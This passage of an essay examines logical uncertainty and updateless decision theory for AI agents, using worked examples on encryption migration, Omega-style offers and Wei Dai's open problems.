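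The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utilities that no program can compute. With such preferences there may be no best policy. For example, if pushing the button were worth slightly more with each day of delay but nothing if the agent never pushed it, waiting one more day would always be better than pushing it on any given day. A commenter argued the opposite by imagining a set of worlds, each containing a utopia that lasts until some program stops. It seems reasonable to prefer every utopia that lasts forever to every one that ends, but no computable utility function can express this preference, because no program can determine for every other program whether it will stop.

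Valuing only propositions doesn't always avoid the difficulty either. In the reviewer's example, a random process picks a program at the start, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. The agent can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program stops, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that no program can compute this. So the agent can't calculate the exact value of its prospects.

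Demski answered that he wanted a theory that allows every coherent preference, in case people have some of these awkward ones. He also thought that people might keep revising their values without ever reaching a final version. In that case, H in Christiano's definition would either never enter a number or enter one too soon. An agent that only keeps estimates can go on revising them, but it can also go on waiting for the program to stop. Demski suggests that people who see it waiting should be able to tell it to push the button now, and that the agent should treat this as evidence about what they value.

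## Which of these problems do AI agents actually face?

Goals defined by a program too long to run are still only proposals, but AI agents routinely rely on unproved mathematics. Every program that sends an encrypted message relies on the unproved assumption that the encryption is hard to break, and so does every AI agent that logs in to a bank for a customer. Real agents therefore have to act under logical uncertainty. It is much less clear whether they ever face a case like Omega's offer, in which it matters what they would have done if the mathematics had turned out differently.

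### Encryption as a bet on mathematics

Public-key encryption lets two computers exchange private messages without first sharing a secret. Each computer publishes one key and keeps another private. To read the messages, an eavesdropper who has only the published keys must solve a mathematical problem that seems too hard. RSA, a method from 1977, relies on a problem of this kind: multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product seems very difficult. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that nobody has proved such problems are hard.

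The existence of a weakness is a logical fact, because nothing in the physical world can change whether there is a fast method of solving such a problem, but whether an attacker finds it by next year is an empirical fact. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on how hard certain mathematical problems are. In Cryptomania, public-key encryption is possible. In Minicrypt, people who already share a key can keep secrets, but strangers can't agree on a key in public. AI Frontiers reports a broad consensus that we live in one of these two worlds. Nobody knows which, even though the answer doesn't depend on any future event.

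Some of these bets have already failed. SIKE, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, passed early tests at NIST, the US standards agency, but researchers broke it in 2022 with an hour of computing on an ordinary PC. In July 2026, researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither result affected a system in use.

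That changed in December, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that keep online data safe. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithms. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

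The logically omniscient agent of standard theory would have known about these weaknesses from the beginning. The engineers who chose the affected algorithms didn't, and no bounded agent could have met that standard. The engineers needed a sensible credence that a weakness existed and a way to act on it.

### Whether to switch early

Suppose a company uses an old encryption scheme and can replace it with a post-quantum one now or in five years. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Switching costs $4 million now but only $2 million in five years, when the tools will be better. If an attacker breaks the company's encryption in the meantime, the company loses $100 million. Its credence that the old scheme has a serious weakness is 0.2. If there is one, its credence that an attacker will exploit it within five years is 0.4. It gives the new scheme a 0.02 chance of failing in that time.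 It can also run both schemes together for $5 million, so that an attacker has to break both.

| Choice | Cost of the change | Chance of a break | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait five years | 2 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Switch now | 4 | 0.02 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Run both now | 5 | 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016 | 5 + 0.16 = 5.16 |

The company should switch now even though it is 80% sure that the old scheme is sound. Switching costs 6 and waiting costs 2 + 40p, where p is the company's credence that the scheme is weak, so waiting costs more whenever p is above 0.1. Once the company learns for certain that the scheme is weak, waiting costs 42.

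The same arithmetic appears in arguments about quantum computers, where the main uncertainty is empirical. *bitcoin and quantum computing* (2026) multiplies an illustrative 10% chance that a sufficiently powerful machine will exist by about 2030 by a 50% chance that Bitcoin won't have upgraded in time, to get a 5% risk. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, argues that engineers should ask whether they are sure such a machine won't exist by 2030, rather than whether they are sure it will, because their users want much better than even odds of being safe.

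There are also reasons to wait. *Quantum Y2K* (2026) points out that post-quantum keys and signatures are ten to a hundred times larger than the old ones, and that confidence in a new scheme takes many years to build. In the example, switching now is no better than waiting if the new scheme has a 0.06 chance of failing. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, discusses recent AI-assisted work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the leading post-quantum schemes. That work includes a quantum attack on certain lattices, but she says the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten deployed systems, and that attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream schemes have not improved. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

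Running both schemes looks best in the table, but this depends on two assumptions. The first is that the extra cost is small. Valsorda thinks it is for agreeing on a key, but he expects the added complexity for digital signatures to delay the whole change. The second is that the two schemes fail independently. If we live in Minicrypt, where no public-key encryption can be secure, one discovery might lead to attacks on both. If the chance that both fail is 0.01 instead of 0.0016, running both costs 6, the same as using the new scheme alone.

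The December announcement left most companies unsure whether it applied to them. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Valsorda's inference that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are among the most common tools for setting up secure connections, are probably affected. If a company using them gave this a credence of 0.7, the cost of waiting would rise to 2 + 40 × 0.7 = 30, so it wouldn't need to know the details before switching. Attackers can also record messages now and decrypt them later, and the US National Security Agency warned in the advisory that adversaries are already doing this. Waiting therefore also puts at risk any secrets sent today that must stay secret for years.

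### How long to search for a weakness

The company could also pay an AI to look for a weakness before it decides. Suppose its credence in a weakness is only 0.05. Ignoring the option of running both, waiting costs an average of 2 + 40 × 0.05 = 4, which is less than the 6 for switching. A search certain to find any weakness would let the company switch only if there was one, which would lower the average cost to 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.2, so the search is worth up to 1.8. If it would find an existing weakness only half the time, it is worth 0.9.

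The company should also lower its credence that a weakness exists by the right amount after a failed search. If the search had an even chance of finding an existing weakness, failure lowers the credence from 0.05 to about 0.026. A second search of the same strength is then worth about half as much as the first, as long as it doesn't just repeat the same ideas. Eventually another search costs more than it is worth, and the company should stop. As with the bet on a large prime, applying this rule requires credences about the computation itself. The most important here is how likely the AI is to find a weakness if one exists.

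Those credences are easier to check when they favor a break than when they favor security. AI Frontiers notes that an attack either recovers the key or doesn't, which gives a clear signal for training models by trial and error. No test that quick can confirm that no attack exists. Training can therefore correct a model that wrongly claims a break much sooner than one that wrongly claims a scheme is safe.

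The second mistake can be expensive. Suppose a model is 95% confident that each of 100 schemes is safe, but 15 of them are weak. Its user waits in every case, expecting an average cost of 4 per scheme. The true average is 2 + 40 × 0.15 = 8, so switching at a cost of 6 would have been better. A tester can find such errors by grouping a model's mathematical claims by stated confidence and checking what share of each group turns out to be true. If 85% of the claims made with 95% confidence are true, the user should treat the next one as 85% likely. This correction requires similar questions whose answers become known, but whether an encryption scheme is hard to break may stay unresolved for decades.

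*The 2040 Cryptography Wager* describes a bet on a question of this kind between two cryptographers, Matthew Green and Filippo Valsorda, with a donation to charity at stake. They are betting on which of two schemes suffers a practical break first. Valsorda wins if a quantum computer breaks an elliptic curve scheme called X25519, and Green wins if mathematicians find a way for ordinary computers to break the lattice scheme ML-KEM-768. Valsorda's side depends mainly on engineering, while Green's depends on whether a fast method exists, which is a logical fact, and on somebody finding it by the end of 2040. A bet on mathematics can easily leave out a possible result. If the December weakness lets ordinary computers break X25519, neither condition is met, because the bet as described requires a quantum computer for that scheme.

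### A realistic version of Omega's offer

None of this requires logical updatelessness. A company following UDT would abandon its current scheme if a weakness turned up, even if it once thought that scheme was probably sound, because switching is then the best policy by its prior. An updateful company would switch at the same moment. The two act differently only if someone's treatment of the company depends on what it would have done if the mathematics had come out the other way.

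Encryption can create such a case. Suppose a company called Alder relies on elliptic curves and another called Birch relies on lattices. Exactly one of the two methods has a fatal weakness, and each company has a credence of one half that its own method is the weak one. The company with the weak method will need emergency help, which is worth 10 to it and would cost the other company 1 to provide. Before they know which method is weak, a promise of mutual help is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 to each company. If elliptic curves turn out to be weak, Birch has nothing to gain by helping. Alder can only say that it would have helped Birch if lattices had been weak, which was mathematically impossible.

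The obvious solution is to sign a contract in advance. Companies already insure each other against events that are just as uncertain to them, and Green and Valsorda made their bet without a theory of impossible worlds. Ordinary commitments should cover most cases like this one, because people who understand a mathematical question well enough to have a credence about it can usually write a contract whose terms depend on the answer.

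Contracts don't cover situations that nobody foresaw. If Alder and Birch never discussed the matter, Birch has no reason to have a policy of helping unless that policy would have made Alder more likely to help Birch. Let q be the increase in the chance that Alder helps. The policy's expected value is ½ × 10q − ½ × 1, which is positive only if q is above 0.1. If the two companies are run by people who have never met, q may well be close to zero. A reputation for helping could raise q, but then Birch has an ordinary reason to help now.

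### The case that AI agents will need more than contracts

AI agents may be much easier to predict than companies. If Alder and Birch both let copies of the same model negotiate for them, Alder's copy can predict Birch's by working out what it would do in Birch's place. A company with access to the other's program could also run it many times on a false report that lattices had failed, and see whether the program helps. The company would then be a realistic Omega, though an agent that could check the report might notice that it was false.

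Cooperation between copies doesn't by itself support logical updatelessness. DiGiovanni, who wrote about agents that decline to read each other's programs, points out that an agent can favour cooperating with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma on purely evidential grounds. Each copy treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, without having to ignore any mathematics. The difficulty begins when a calculation puts the two copies in different positions, as it does for Alder and Birch.

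AI agents may also make binding commitments, or write the programs that succeed them, before they have done much mathematics. An agent that expects offers like Omega's would then choose a successor that pays. This is the main reason to think an updateful rule is unstable. But the known proofs that an updateless agent would keep its own rule don't cover logical uncertainty, so they don't show that logical updatelessness would be more stable.

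The commenter who wanted agents to update on everything they calculate asked Martín Soto why logical versions of Omega's offer should be common. Soto agreed that they wouldn't be common in their original form, but he expected equivalent situations in bargaining between several agents, where some priors would lead agents into commitment races. To the commenter, the bargaining examples seemed to suggest that logical updatelessness could lead to terrible decisions, not that anyone needed it. The commenter also thought that ordinary commitments could deal with some of these situations. Soto replied that an agent has to choose such commitments before it has thought much, so it may choose badly.

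That answer also applies to an agent that adopts logical updatelessness early, because it too relies on credences it formed before it had thought much, and it does so for every later decision instead of for a few chosen deals. The best argument for going beyond contracts is therefore that AI agents might encounter many valuable bargains they couldn't have foreseen, with partners that can reliably tell what the agents would have done. Nobody has described such a bargain in enough detail to estimate how often it would arise.

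### Dai's list of open problems

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, no longer presents it as a solution. In his 2023 essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed seven problems:

1. People seem to care about themselves in particular, but UDT ranks whole histories of the world and has no place for "me". A woman about to step into a copying machine may want to divide her money equally between the copies, while each copy afterwards wants all of it.
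2. Commitment races extend to logical facts, and it isn't clear how to make logical updatelessness work.
3. Philosophers disagree about what to infer from one's own existence. UDT treats the rival answers as different preferences, which may only avoid the question, and it doesn't explain where those preferences come from.
4. A few agents that follow causal decision theory can do better than the UDT agents around them.
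5. Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than it is for causal ones.
6. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, so it is unclear how people could apply it.
7. Nobody has settled how an agent should interpret "if I did X" when its program already determines whether it will do X.

The fourth problem matters to anyone choosing a decision rule for a machine. Suppose 99% of agents follow UDT, the rest follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (0.7 each if both cooperate, 0.3 each if both defect, and 1 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0). The UDT agents cooperate because they nearly always play one another, and they average 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693. The causal agents defect and average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993. If the proportions were reversed, everyone would defect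 and get 0.3, so the UDT agents would gain no similar advantage from being rare.

One reply to Dai compared this to getting away with cheating while everyone else believes that nobody can. On that view, the causal agents gain by passing for UDT agents, not by having a better decision theory. That seems right, but a developer who expected most other agents to follow UDT would still profit by releasing a few that defected, unless the other agents could inspect the defectors' programs.

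The problem about source code also limits how far UDT applies to present AI agents. Dai described an agent as a program because this seemed to give an exact meaning to "the consequences of doing X". If S is the agent's code, the consequences are whatever follows logically from the statement that S outputs X. A language model could in principle receive the billions of numbers that make up its own code, but in practice it can't deduce its next decision from them, just as a person can't deduce hers from a list of her neurons. It can run a copy of itself and see what the copy does, but this gives it experimental evidence rather than a proof.

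One of the developers of infra-Bayesian physicalism told Dai that all seven of his problems reduce to two questions within that research programme, and that its progress supports the intuition behind UDT. During the discussion, she withdrew some of her claims about how such agents would bargain. Dai said that new approaches to philosophical problems often look close to success before further difficulties appear, and he still considered most of the seven problems "wide open".

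### Why academic philosophers have not taken it up

Dai has said he expected at least some academics to go from excitement about UDT to puzzlement at its problems, as he did, but few have. He gives two reasons on the supporters' side: nobody has found a rigorous version of UDT without serious open problems, and he dislikes writing academic papers. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar complaint about rigour in a podcast interview, saying it was unclear exactly what UDT and its relatives are supposed to be. However, a paper on functional decision theory, the close relative of UDT that Schwarz criticised, did appear in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

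Dai also suggested that academia had a blind spot, because nobody there seemed to regard the combination of updatelessness and logical uncertainty as the most promising direction in the field. Other participants objected that philosophers had studied similar ideas for decades. In 1990 Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", in which an agent carries out its earlier plan even when a different act now looks better. In 2010 Christopher Meacham described "cohesive" decision theory, under which an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do. One participant had the impression that most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational or confused.

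Dai accepted that Meacham's theory is very close to the updateless part of UDT, but replied that it lacks the logical part. In the digit-of-pi case, if the agent's earlier self has credences that obey the ordinary laws of probability, it already knows that the digit is even, so it would never have bound itself to pay Omega. Meacham's rule can recommend paying only if it is combined with a theory of credences for an agent that doesn't know all of mathematics. The academic work therefore anticipated much of UDT, but not the problem of logical updatelessness.

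Another explanation involves values. Dai suspects that philosophers assume people care about themselves in particular, and they are less interested than he is in designing AI. Someone who cares about her present self has a reason to keep the $100, since paying Omega benefits only a version of her that doesn't exist. Dai doubts that an AI needs such values, or that its makers would want it to have them.

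### What is rational, what to build and what training produces

One participant in that discussion thought that people often argue past each other because they mix up three questions: whether updatelessness is rational, whether designers should build it into an AI, and whether advanced AIs will adopt it by themselves. Answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

The dispute about rationality is sharpest in a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. A woman must take one of two boxes. She can see a live bomb in the left-hand box, which will burn her to death if she takes it. The right-hand box will cover her house in glitter, which will take her a few hours to clean up. A predictor that errs once in 10^24 cases put the bomb there only because it predicted she would take the right-hand box. Under functional decision theory, she should take the left-hand box. A woman with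 that policy almost never finds a bomb, so before the prediction the policy saves her the cleaning at a 1 in 10^24 risk of death. If avoiding the cleaning is worth $100 to her, the policy is better unless she values her life at more than 10^26 dollars. Critics find it absurd that someone who can see the bomb should burn to death because the policy does better on average.

Both sides accept the calculation but disagree about whether a rational choice is the one that looks best now or the one that belongs to the best policy. Evidence about AI agents can't settle that disagreement.

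Designers are in a different position because they choose a policy before the agent meets any particular case. Dai isn't sure whether he would pay Omega himself, but he is more confident that we should build AIs that pay. His view is reasonable for a single offer that the designers can foresee, since a machine that pays is worth $4,950 by their own credences. The case for making an AI updateless about all of mathematics is much weaker, because nobody can yet specify the prior it should use, and Wyeth objects that one early mathematical mistake might mislead it forever. For now, designers can get most of the benefit by building agents that keep their contracts. In the encryption example, a contract gives Alder and Birch the full 4.5.

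A trained system's behavior depends on how its training assigns credit. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 of Omega's offers, each about a new digit that is too distant for the agent to calculate, and half the digits are even. One training method strengthens whatever act came before a good result. The agent acts only in the 500 even cases, where paying always loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it learns to refuse. The $10,000 prizes don't change this, because they come in cases where the agent took no action for the method to strengthen. Another method tries out whole programs and keeps the one with the highest total. A program that pays earns 500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100 = $4.95 million and one that refuses earns nothing, so this method selects a program that pays.

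Reinforcement learning for language models mostly resembles the method that strengthens particular acts, which suggests that it won't produce logical updatelessness by accident. But the models also learn from human writing, including essays that argue for paying Omega, and a model may repeat those arguments without acting on them.

A test of a model's behaviour, as opposed to its opinion of Newcomb-like puzzles (problems in which a predictor has foreseen the agent's choice), would therefore need a logical coin that the model hasn't memorised. The output of a newly written program would be suitable, unlike a well-known digit of pi. Some copies of the model would choose a policy before running the program, some would decide after the experimenter told them the result, and some would decide after running the program themselves. A model that agreed in advance to pay but refused in both of the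 other groups would be updateful. If it paid after being told the result but refused after running the program, it would be updateless about what it observes but not about what it calculates. Paying would also have to mean giving up something the model had been trained to keep, such as part of the computing budget for its next task.
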